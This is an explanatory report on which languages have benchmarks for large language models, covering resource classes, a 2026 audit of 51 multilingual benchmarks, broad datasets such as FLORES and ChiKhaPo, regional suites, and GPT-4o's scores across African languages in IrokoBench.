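# Which Languages Have Benchmarks for Large Language Models, What Those Benchmarks Test, and What Is Missing

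## What is a low-resource language, and how is a model tested in one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people write to them in many more languages than anyone tests. A model's skill in a language depends a good deal on how much text in that language it was trained on. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) reports that just twenty languages make up about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers draw on heavily.

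A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Unlabelled data is plain text, such as web pages or Wikipedia articles. Labelled data is text to which people have added the answer a program should learn to give, such as a translation beside each sentence or the word "positive" or "negative" beside each film review. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives Swahili and Burmese as examples and identifies poor data quality as a second problem besides scarcity.

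Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) used a language model to go through the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the main archive of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Researchers had applied "low-resource" or a similar term to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with more than a billion.

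### How many languages there are

The number of languages in the world is usually given as about 7,000. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, SIL Global's catalogue of languages, lists 7,170 living languages. According to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), this count includes even languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more, provided that a community still identifies with them.

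Glottolog, a catalogue by academic linguists, has a higher figure of 7,674 spoken first languages as of March 2026, or 8,238 entries including sign languages, pidgins and some more unusual categories (*About Languoids*). Its editors treat two forms of speech as separate languages when their speakers cannot understand each other, and they keep extinct languages if enough words survive to classify them. Ethnologue's editors also weigh whether two groups share a literature or an identity. Neither rule settles every case. Speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu understand each other almost completely, yet most catalogues list them separately.

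The number of languages a benchmark covers depends on the codes used to count them. The international standard ISO 639-3 gives each language a three-letter code, but it also has codes for groups of languages. Arabic counts as one language under its group code and 30 under the narrower codes, and Chinese counts as one or 19. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, a chart from a non-profit research group, had to reconcile the two systems because Wikipedia uses the group codes while FineWeb2, a large collection of filtered web text, mostly uses the narrower ones. A test in Standard Arabic therefore covers "Arabic" on one list and one of 30 Arabic languages on another. Many datasets also add the writing system to the code, so a language written in two scripts gets two entries. For this reason, Belebele, a widely used reading test, lists 122 "language variants" rather than 122 languages.

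### The six resource classes

Most work on low-resource languages still relies on a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). For each of 2,485 languages, the paper counted the labelled datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. It also counted Wikipedia pages, as a proxy for unlabelled text. Each dataset counted as one unit whatever its size, because tasks need different amounts of data. A translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system can manage with about 100,000. The paper then plotted the languages by these two counts and divided the plot into six classes.

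| Class | Name | Example | Languages | Speakers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually none of either kind |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some plain text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled datasets |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion | Strong web presence, too little labelled data |
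| 4 | Underdogs | Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much plain text, less labelled data than class 5 |
| 5 | Winners | English | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both |

The speaker column shows how many people speak the languages in each class, but it was not used to sort them. Classes 0 and 1 together contain 97% of the languages and about two billion speakers.

The cutoff for "low-resource" on this scale is a convention that varies between papers. *MLAIRE* (2026), a paper on multilingual search, follows a common one in which classes 0 to 2 are low-resource, class 3 is in the middle, and classes 4 and 5 are high-resource. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3. The choice determines whether class 3 languages such as Indonesian, Hebrew and Afrikaans count as low-resource. Afrikaans is the only African language in that class. Swahili,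 in class 2, is low-resource under either convention.

Zamir and colleagues also point out that the scale predates today's language models and that the web has changed a great deal since. They propose four tiers based on the number of words a language has in FineWeb2: extreme-low (up to 5 million), low (up to 2 billion), mid (up to 100 billion) and high (more than 100 billion). Massoud and Ahmadi tested the old classes against their own index, which scores languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, from web text to printed grammars. When they compared languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time. But the classes accounted for only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone ranged from 0 to 60. Nearly half of the languages in class 0 now appear in at least one digital resource, while about one in eight has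 no resources at all, not even a grammar or a dictionary. The classes are therefore a good guide to which of two languages has more resources, but only a rough guide to what resources each one has.

### Few data is not the same as few speakers

The 2020 paper opens by comparing two national languages, Dutch and Somali. Dutch had 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 18 million speakers, about 5,500 articles and 2 datasets. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which introduces a cleaned collection of Somali web text, gives newer figures of 25 million speakers for Somali and 24 million for Dutch. Some of the change must come from different ways of counting, since Dutch is very unlikely to have lost five million speakers in six years. Although the newer figures give the two languages about the same number of speakers, the Dutch text collections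 are still far larger than anything available for Somali.

Like Somali, other languages with many speakers are in low classes. Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, has 57 million speakers, including second-language speakers, according to *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), but is in class 2. Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, is in class 1, together with Cherokee. Zamir and colleagues note that Saraiki in Pakistan and Kituba in central Africa have millions of speakers but very little text online, while Icelandic has a strong web presence despite its small population. Massoud and Ahmadi found that Basque and Welsh score far above what their populations would predict, which they credit to the work of institutions and volunteers. Across the whole index, the rank correlation between a language's number of speakers and its score was 0.456, where 0 means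 no relation and 1 means the same order. Languages with more speakers therefore tend to score higher, but the number of speakers leaves most of the differences unexplained.

Some languages appear to have fewer resources than they do because of how data is labeled. In the same index, the code for Malay covers roughly 250 million speakers but has a score of only 24, because researchers label most data from the Malay-Indonesian continuum as Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world. A developer who looked up only the Malay code would badly underestimate what is available.

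Persian is a different sort of exception, because it has a relatively large amount of text but lacks labelled data. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian was the main language of 0.70% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, which put it among the top twenty languages and slightly ahead of Arabic at 0.65%. The lack of labelled data particularly affects testing, because somebody has to label each test item with the right answer. A language can therefore have enough text to train a model but little data to test it.

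### What a test looks like

Researchers compare models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a scoring rule. An item is one question plus whatever the scorer needs to mark it. Take this one:

*Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar? (A) oxygen (B) nitrogen (C) carbon dioxide (D) hydrogen*

The item consists of the question, the four options and the key, C. Under one scoring rule, the model writes a letter and the tester compares it with the key. Under another, the tester reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the four letters and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The two rules can give the same model different scores. A model that gives C the highest probability passes under the second rule, but may fail under the first if it replies with a rambling sentence or in the wrong language. The usual summary under both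 rules is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right.

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of such items right. This is chance level: 25% with four options, 50% with two. If a model truly knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

so that a score of 40% corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers. Real models do not guess blindly, of course, and the formula is only a rough correction. Luck matters too. On a test of 100 items, pure guessing will land anywhere between about 17% and 33% most of the time; on 1,000 items the range narrows to about 22% to 28%. Scores in low-resource languages often sit near chance and the tests are often short, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean nothing.

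The prompt, the text given to the model, also affects the result. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question, perhaps with a line of instructions. In few-shot testing, it first shows a few other questions with their correct answers, often five. These examples mainly show the model what form the answer should take, and they can raise its score without changing what it knows. For a low-resource language, the tester must also decide, for example, whether to write the instructions and examples in that language or in English. Scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the testers made the same choices.

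### MMLU, the English original

The four-option format is popular largely because of Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), an English test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. The largest version of GPT-3, the leading model at the time, got about 44% right, which by the formula above is equivalent to knowing about a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. Model developers began reporting MMLU scores with each release, and the test became a common measure of general knowledge.

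MMLU was easy to copy into other languages for several reasons. Its questions are multiple-choice, so marking works the same way in every language. Open-ended answers are much harder to mark. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, warn that the standard automatic measures, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, work poorly in languages with many word forms or unsettled spelling. Translators of MMLU can also keep the answer key and translate only the text, which is how Zamir and colleagues produced versions of a shortened edition in Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut. School subjects exist everywhere, so a team that prefers not to translate can use the same format with questions from its own country's exams. Testers call both kinds localized MMLUs. A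 team can set the result from either kind beside a familiar English score, although only a translated version has the same questions.

### Three kinds of gap

Most languages have no test at all. Without one, nobody can check a developer's claim that a model supports a language, since including the language in the training data doesn't show how well the model performs in it. The Pacific is the clearest example. It has over 1,400 living languages, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found two of them in the benchmarks they audited.

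Other languages have tests for only one or two tasks. The audit sorted tests into 15 task categories, including translation, reasoning, coding and safety. The best-resourced languages had tests in a median of 14 categories, while languages in classes 0 to 2 typically had them in one to three. For class 0, translation and sorting texts by sentiment or topic made up more than half of all dataset-language pairs (one dataset in one language). A good translation score is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model can explain fractions in that language or will refuse a dangerous request.

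Tests in a language can cover many tasks and still miss how its speakers use it, or what they know. Of the dataset-language pairs in the audit, 56% were translations from English. Translation often leaves stiff, unnatural wording, which researchers call translationese, so a model may do well on such text and still struggle with the way people actually write. Translated tests also keep the original's subject matter. MMLU has sections on American history and American law, so a faithful Chichewa version would test a language spoken in Malawi with questions about United States courts. Models can also make cultural mistakes in what they write. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist from Sri Lanka, says her team has seen models write mathematics problems for Sri Lankan pupils in which a traveller from Britain brings Ceylon tea to Sri Lanka as a gift.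 A benchmark that checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake.

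## How many languages have any benchmark, and which have none?

In the most detailed recent count, an October 2026 audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India found tests in 219 languages, about 3% of the 7,170 living languages in Ethnologue. That figure depends heavily on which benchmarks they chose and on what counts as a test. If single-word translation counts, the number rises above 2,700.

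### How the team counted

The team looked for benchmarks in the research literature, on leaderboards and in community repositories, and kept 51 that are publicly available. Some are widely cited, such as XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Others come from local research communities, such as IrokoBench for African languages. The team gives no formal rule for inclusion. By my count, 15 of the 51 are for Indian languages, three are for African languages, and none is specifically for the indigenous languages of the Americas. There were also many more benchmarks to choose from. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) surveys more than 2,000 non-English benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. Many of those will test languages the audit already covers, but some won't.

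A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the first round of data extraction. It listed the datasets and languages in each benchmark's paper, and recorded whether each dataset was a translation, whether native speakers had annotated it, and whether its content reflected the local culture. It gave a confidence rating and a supporting passage from the benchmark's paper for each of these three judgements. The team added language family and script from Glottolog and the resource class from the 2020 scale. Reviewers then checked the entries in a web interface, which required them to look at certain datasets with missing or uncertain values. The paper doesn't report how often they overruled the model, so the error rate of the first round is unknown.

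Twenty-two of the 51 benchmarks are suites that partly or wholly reuse other people's datasets, so the team counted each dataset-language pair once, however many suites contained it. This left 242 datasets and about 2,400 pairs.

### Regions, families and scripts

The table combines two sets of numbers from the audit's charts, the languages in each region and the dataset-language pairs they have between them.

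| Region | Languages | Dataset-language pairs | Pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 8.8 |
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15.4 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 14.8 |
| Southeast Asia | 22 | 211 | 9.6 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 14 | 121 | 8.6 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 6.7 |
| East Asia | 6 | 133 | 22.2 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |

The team listed two more languages under "Eurasia". Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages in the table, but Africa has around 2,000 languages, so the share covered is no higher than the world average.

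The appendix to Uppadhyay and colleagues' paper lists at least one language for every region, although their discussion says that entire regions are completely absent. In their abstract, they call Oceania, the Americas and Central Asia "near-zero". That is a fair description of the Americas, where 14 languages have only 23 pairs between them, under 1% of the total, but not of Central Asia, where nine languages have 60 pairs. Ten of the 23 American pairs test inference, the same task as XNLI. This matches a single dataset, AmericasNLI, which covers ten indigenous languages, including Bribri, Asháninka and Shipibo-Konibo. For some of them it is probably the only entry.

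The Pacific has the least benchmark coverage of any region, however it is counted. The audit's claim that the entire Oceanic branch of the Austronesian family is missing can't be right, because Māori belongs to that branch and is in both Belebele and the translation test FLORES-101, which are among the 51 benchmarks. The two Pacific languages in the audit are probably Māori and Samoan.

The Indo-European family, which includes English and Hindi, has 83 of the 219 languages (38%). Atlantic-Congo, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, has 39, almost all because of a few Africa-focused benchmarks. Afro-Asiatic has 20, Austronesian 18, Turkic nine and Sino-Tibetan eight. The audit covers 29 families, but 16 of them have only 17 languages between them. This leaves out little in the case of Japanese, which has few relatives, but the audit includes only two of the several dozen Quechuan languages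 in the Andes.

Latin is the most common script, with 118 languages, followed by Arabic with 16, Devanagari (the script of Hindi) with 14 and Cyrillic with 13. The team's chart gives Latin as 65% of all languages, but its bars cover only 182 of the 219 languages, and the share of the full 219 is 54%. The team also warns that the Ethiopic, Khmer and Burmese scripts appear in only one to three benchmarks. They may have meant languages, because the chart has two languages each for Ethiopic and Burmese, and Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, is in at least four of the 51 benchmarks.

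### How many languages have only one test

Of the 219 languages, 48 (22%) appear in only one dataset and 82 (37%) in only one benchmark, according to the April 2026 version of the paper by Uppadhyay and colleagues. The October version wrongly gives the 48 languages as 37% of the total, because they switched from counting benchmarks to counting datasets without updating the percentage. The 36% in the abstract is also the benchmark figure, apart from a small rounding difference.

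At least 34 languages have several datasets that all belong to one benchmark. For each of these languages, one team assembled all the tests, and no other benchmark provides a check on its work.

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic are at the top of the distribution, in the group the October paper labels "19 or more datasets". This is probably a benchmark count as well, since the ten class 5 languages average 36 datasets each. The paper calls the whole group high-resource, although Swahili is in class 2. The next table lists the audit's languages beside the 2020 scale.

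| Resource class | Languages on the 2020 scale | Languages in the audit | Average datasets per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 67 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 222 | 76 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 19 | 17 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 28 | 28 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 36.0 |

Nearly every language in class 2 and above has at least one test, compared with about a third in class 1 and about 3% in class 0. Thousands of languages aren't on the scale at all. Class 2 languages have about as many datasets on average as class 4 languages. Many class 2 languages are African or Indian, and dedicated suites cover those well. The audit includes more languages in classes 4 and 5 than the scale does, probably because the team counted some varieties of Chinese or Arabic separately.

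### The widest datasets

A few very broad datasets cover most of the languages that have any test, and several of the best known share the same text. FLORES-200 is a translation benchmark in 204 languages. According to *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025), professional translators translated sentences from English Wikipedia into 203 other languages, and the public test set has 1,012 sentences per language. Testers compare a model's translations with the human ones. FLORES+, its successor, has 212 languages.

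SIB-200 reuses FLORES sentences to test whether a model can recognise a topic. Annotators sorted the English sentences into seven topics, such as health, sports and politics, and the developers gave the same label to every translation. Belebele tests reading comprehension with questions about passages that its developers put together from FLORES sentences. A language that appears in all three benchmarks is therefore tested on the same underlying text each time, and a translator's mistake can affect all three.

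Beyene and colleagues built mSTEB, a combined benchmark for text and speech, from existing datasets. They accepted only data that people had written, translated or labelled, and required each task to cover several parts of the world. Four of their five text tasks rely on FLORES. For the fifth, natural language inference, they pooled 13 datasets to cover 59 languages. This suggests that without FLORES, the number of languages with a test made by people would fall from roughly 200 to about 60 at best for most tasks.

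The audit's total of 219 languages is too low even for some of the material the team was working with. MMTEB, a benchmark for search and text classification that is on the audit's list of 51, has more than 250 languages by its developers' count. The list also includes the older FLORES-101, which has about half as many languages as FLORES-200. The team used FLORES-200, which has 204 languages, elsewhere in the paper to check whether models had seen the test items in training. It includes Māori, Samoan, Fijian and Tok Pisin, so a count that included all of it would have at least four Pacific languages, not two.

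Other datasets cover more than 200 languages without FLORES by using existing text. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) contains reading questions that a language model wrote about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Nine are Pacific languages (Māori, Samoan, Tongan, Fijian, Hawaiian, Tahitian, Chamorro, Tok Pisin and Bislama), under 1% of the region's 1,400. The number of living languages is below 306 because the list counts Portuguese and Mandarin twice and includes nine constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Volapük, and several ancient ones, such as Gothic and Old English. Smart aimed for 5,000 questions in each language but ran out of articles in 101 of them. Tigrinya, with millions of speakers in Ethiopia and Eritrea, has 385 questions, and Cherokee has 185.

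Taxi1500 covers more than 1,500 languages by using the Bible, the most translated book. Models must sort verses by theme. As with SIB-200, annotators labelled the English text, and the developers copied the labels to the matching verses in other languages. A good score shows that a model can get the gist of a Bible verse, but it is a poor guide to how the model would handle a text message or a news report, because the verses' wording is religious and often old-fashioned.

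Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, covers more than 100 language varieties. It covers fewer languages than the other benchmarks because speakers wrote its questions directly in their own languages, which is slower than copying labels.

*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) reaches the most languages, 2,746, by testing single words. In its simplest task, a model translates a word from a bilingual dictionary into or out of English, and the dictionary supplies the correct answer. Harder tasks need more data and cover fewer languages. Those that put the word inside a sentence cover 525, and those that need a full translated sentence cover 211, close to the number in FLORES+. The word lists average about 4,800 words, with a standard deviation of 39,000, so a few languages have huge lists and many must have short ones. Scores on single words correlated with scores on sentence translation,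 so developers can use them as a rough guide for languages with no sentence data.

| Dataset | What the model does | Languages | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA | Chooses the sensible solution to an everyday problem | Over 100 | About 100 |
| Belebele | Answers questions on a short passage | 122 variants | 900 |
| FLORES-200 | Translates sentences | 204 | 1,012 |
| SIB-200 | Names the topic of a sentence | 205 | 204 |
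| MultiWikiQA | Finds an answer in a Wikipedia article | 306 | Up to 5,000 |
| Taxi1500 | Names the theme of a Bible verse | Over 1,500 | About 1,000 |
| ChiKhaPo, word translation | Translates single words | 2,746 | About 4,800 on average |

### The languages with nothing

Even ChiKhaPo, which covers 2,746 languages, leaves out roughly 4,400. Taxi1500 probably covers some of these, but not many. Chang and Bafna put the number of written languages and dialects at a little over 3,800, so most of the languages without any test are probably unwritten or rarely written. Text benchmarks can't cover them. A speech benchmark could, but the speech half of mSTEB relies on FLEURS, recordings in 102 languages of people reading FLORES sentences aloud. A language needs a written translation to be included, so FLEURS excludes unwritten languages too.

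Benchmarks on more specialised subjects also cover fewer languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

### What one test is worth

Even if a language appears only in FLORES, anyone can compare translation systems on the same sentences and check whether a new model is better than the last one. Further tests are also easier to add because the sentences are already translated, which is why SIB-200 and Belebele exist.

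But a model's score on one task is weak evidence of its other abilities. Beyene and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, in all their languages. On SIB-200, which tests whether a model can identify a text's topic, it averaged 75% in African languages and 88% in those of western, northern and southern Europe. On translation out of English, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the letters match a human translation, it averaged 32 for the African languages and 57 for the European ones. The topic scores alone would therefore hide how much worse the model was at writing African languages than European ones.

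SIB-200 is also small, with 204 items per language, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way. If SIB-200 is a language's only dataset, researchers have no other results to settle a close comparison between models.

### Where to look up a language

The audit has a public dashboard where you can search for a language and see which benchmarks cover it, what tasks they contain, and whether they are translations. This is the easiest place to start, but it covers only the audit's 51 benchmarks. MultiWikiQA, Taxi1500 and ChiKhaPo are not among them, so a search for Tongan may well find nothing, although MultiWikiQA has 1,187 Tongan questions.

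*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents a website that shows how well current models do in up to 200 languages. It comes from Germany's development ministry, the development agency GIZ and the research centre DFKI. The site tests new models automatically every day, and visitors can see which models do best in each language. The tests cover translation, topics, general knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and school mathematics. The team chose tests that all began in English to make scores comparable across languages, but the site therefore lacks tests originally written in the other languages.

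The Monitor's scores should also be read with caution. Where test questions were missing in any of the 100 most widely spoken languages, the team used Google Translate, which supplied the MMLU questions in 61 languages, the mathematics problems in 73 and the science questions in 94. To save money, the first version used only ten items for each combination of model, task and language. A model that gets seven out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Pomerenke and colleagues planned to use more items later, and they acknowledge that scores on academic tests may not reflect how useful a model is in practice. For a single low-resource language, the overall pattern across many tasks is more reliable than any one score.

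GlotEval lets developers run more than 20 multilingual benchmarks from one program. It converts the benchmarks' language labels to three-letter ISO codes, so one code finds the same language in all of them. It is less useful to someone who only wants to know which benchmarks exist, and it can't run a benchmark that its developers haven't added. A thorough search therefore also requires checking the language lists of FLORES+, MultiWikiQA and ChiKhaPo for every code a language might have.

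## Which regional suites exist, and what do they contain?

Regional suites cover the languages of one part of the world and test more skills in each than the broadest datasets, which test one or two skills in hundreds of languages. Africa has at least four regional suites. India and Southeast Asia have good ones for their larger languages. The Americas have one well-known test of a single task. Uppadhyay and colleagues found almost nothing for the Pacific.

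In the table, "mixed" means that a suite combines translated items with items that people wrote in the language itself.

| Suite | Languages | Tasks | Origin | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | 17 African | Inference, school maths, knowledge questions | Translated | 2024 |
| Uhura | 6 African | Question answering, including school science | Translated | 2024 |
| AfroBench | 64 African | 15, from translation to hate speech detection | Mixed, mostly existing datasets | 2023, later expanded |
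| Sahara | 517 African for one task, at most 29 for any other | 16 | Mixed, existing datasets | 2025 |
| IndicGenBench | 29 South Asian | Summaries, translation, question answering | Translated | 2024 |
| IndicParam | 11 South Asian | Multiple-choice exam questions | Native | 2025 |
| IndQA | 12 used in India | Open questions on culture and daily life | Native | 2025 |
| SEA-HELM | At least 9 Southeast Asian | Language skills, chat, culture, safety and others | Mixed | 2025, updated 2026 |
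| IberoBench | 5 Iberian | 62 | Mixed | 2025 |
| EuroEval | Nordic, Baltic and other European | Reading, grammar, knowledge and others | Mixed | 2023, as ScandEval |
| MiLiC-Eval | 4 minority languages of China | 9 | Mixed | 2025 |
| AmericasNLI | 10 indigenous American | Inference only | Translated from Spanish | 2022 |

IndicParam, IndQA and AmericasNLI are narrower than a true suite, but each covers something that no other benchmark in its region does. The table leaves out exam sets such as MILU for India, TUMLU for the Turkic languages and UrduMMLU, as well as single-language suites such as KyrgyzLLM-Bench.

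### Africa

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) gave African languages harder tests than earlier datasets, most of which covered fairly simple tasks such as sorting texts by topic. Professional translators translated parts of three English benchmarks. AfriXNLI has 600 pairs of sentences per language, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. AfriMGSM has 250 school mathematics word problems, and the model must produce the exact number. AfriMMLU has 500 MMLU questions, 100 each from elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and "global facts".

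The team picked those five of MMLU's 57 subjects because they seemed the least tied to one culture and the simplest to translate. Many African countries teach technical subjects only in English or French, so a question on college chemistry, for example, is very hard to translate into Luganda. The work took about two months, and translators were paid only after a coordinator for their language had reviewed and corrected the text. Translating 1,020 inference items cost only about $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria. The translators for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, so the knowledge questions in those languages are translations of a translation. The seventeenth language, Vai from Liberia, is only in the mathematics set.

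*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest African suite that still tests a range of skills. It combines 22 datasets for 15 tasks and has grown since its first version. It includes all three parts of IrokoBench, as well as material originally written in African languages, such as tweets that annotators labelled for sentiment or hate speech. One Yoruba tweet calls Igbo people brainless. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it as merely abusive when the prompt contained no examples, but correctly labelled it as hate speech when given five. *AfroBench* also adds one new dataset, in which the model must restore the accents and tone marks removed from sentences in Fon, Ghomálá', Igbo, Wolof and Yoruba.

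AfroBench's coverage of 64 languages depends mostly on two datasets. FLORES has translations in 58 languages, and SIB-200 has topic labels in 55. The other 20 datasets cover between three and 31 languages each, and 60% of the languages are in fewer than five datasets. A developer interested in a particular language would therefore need to check which tasks include it.

Sahara is much broader, covering 517 languages, 16 tasks and 30 datasets, according to *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025). One dataset includes all 517 languages and tests whether a model can name the language of a text. The next widest task, translation, covers 29 languages, and two tasks cover only one. For nearly 490 languages, Sahara therefore tests only whether a model can recognise the language, which is weak evidence of whether it can read or write it.

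The published results are even weaker evidence about any single language. To save effort, the team tested models on 600 random items per task, an average of little more than one item for each of the 517 languages. GPT-4o had the best result of the 13 models, naming the right language 21% of the time, but the sample is too small to measure how well it identified any particular language. Sahara has a public leaderboard where developers can submit new models, but it accepts only models that anyone can download, so the leading commercial systems can't be submitted.

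Uhura is much smaller, with two question-answering datasets in six languages. AfroBench (Ojo et al.) includes its elementary science questions. GPT-4o averaged 86% on these in 2024, compared with 60% on MMLU-style questions, so the science questions probably don't distinguish well between today's best models.

Marivate (2026) reports in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that fewer than 80 of 2,144 African languages appear in any benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with the 517 languages in Sahara unless Marivate excludes language identification, which seems sensible. Adelani and colleagues left out the Nilo-Saharan, Austronesian and Khoisan languages because they lacked either translator contacts or money. AfroBench includes seven Nilotic languages and one Austronesian language, but no Khoisan languages.

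Adebara and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to government policy. Official languages get newspapers, schoolbooks and broadcasts, which become data. Nigeria has 512 indigenous languages and recognises three of them at regional level, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which are also the only Nigerian languages in IrokoBench. Some gaps may close soon. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) sets out a plan, not yet carried out as of September 2026, for tests in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia and Angola.

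### One model, from Swahili to Ewe

IrokoBench uses the same questions in every language, so its scores can be compared directly across languages. The scores here are for GPT-4o from 2024, because Adelani and colleagues published its results for each language. That model is out of date as a guide to what models can do. All scores are percentages, and each column uses the best of five prompts.

| Language | Knowledge questions | School maths | Inference |
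|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.4 | 84.0 | 89.2 |
| Swahili | 77.4 | 78.8 | 71.5 |
| Hausa | 67.2 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| Yoruba | 61.2 | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| Lingala | 61.0 | 51.2 | 32.7 |
| Luganda | 52.8 | 51.6 | 69.8 |
| Twi | 43.2 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Wolof | 37.8 | 28.0 | 52.7 |
| Ewe | 33.6 | 8.8 | 45.0 |
| Chance level | 25 | About 0 | 33 |

On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 10 points lower in Swahili than in English and 54 points lower in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. The real gaps are larger, since its scores after correcting for guessing were about 83% in English, 70% in Swahili and 11% in Ewe.

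Most of that 11% comes from arithmetic. GPT-4o answered 55% of the elementary mathematics questions correctly in Ewe and 61% in Wolof, probably because numbers look the same in any language. In the other four subjects it averaged 30% in both languages, compared with 76% in Swahili and 87% in English. With 400 questions, 30% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A user who asked the model about geography in Ewe would have got almost nothing useful, although the overall score of 33.6% suggests partial competence.

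GPT-4o did about as well in Lingala as in Yoruba on the knowledge questions, but its Lingala inference score was no better than guessing. The four other models that Adelani and colleagues reported in detail also scored no better than guessing, including a small model that covered Lingala and had trained on 400,000 English inference examples. All five scored between 31.5% and 33.5%, even when the researchers machine-translated the sentences into English first. The most likely explanation is a fault in the dataset, such as an answer key that doesn't match the sentences. AfroBench reuses the dataset, so its Lingala results would have the same fault unless somebody has since corrected it.

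Machine-translating the questions into English raised GPT-4o's knowledge score in Ewe by 10 points, to 43.8%, but lowered it by 10 points in Swahili and by almost six in Wolof. The translation system was poor at Wolof, so the Wolof questions probably lost much of their meaning.

The amount of text a language has online explains a good part of its ranking. Ojo and colleagues compared AfroBench scores with the amount of text in each language in a large web collection. Swahili, with more than 2.4 gigabytes, scored highest among the African languages, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, scored lowest. Adelani and colleagues found the lowest scores in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, each of which had under 50 million characters of text.

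### What newer models score in African languages

GPT-4o averaged about 60% across AfroBench in 2024. The project's web page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leading models in October 2025. Ojo and colleagues later ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on AfroBench-Lite, a cheaper version with seven tasks and 14 African languages. A year later, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) still relies on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. It reports that models identify a text's topic nearly as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, and that Wolof is again the weakest.

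No AfroBench scores seem to be public for the leading models of 2026, probably in part because of cost. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 each on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and another $1,200 on access to open models. These sums are small for an AI company, but a university group has to raise the money again for every new model. The tests themselves are well maintained as part of EleutherAI's standard testing program, but the published scores haven't kept up with new models.

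The newest AfroBench-Lite results are for open models, which anyone can download and train further. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes models from Google, Meta and Alibaba that were further trained on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly web text in 20 African languages with some code and mathematics. The best of these, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, averaged 63.6 across the 20 languages, ahead of Google's much larger Gemma 3 27B at 60.7. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's because Yu and colleagues put worked examples in every prompt and scored translations with a measure of meaning, whereas Ojo and colleagues scored them by comparing letters.

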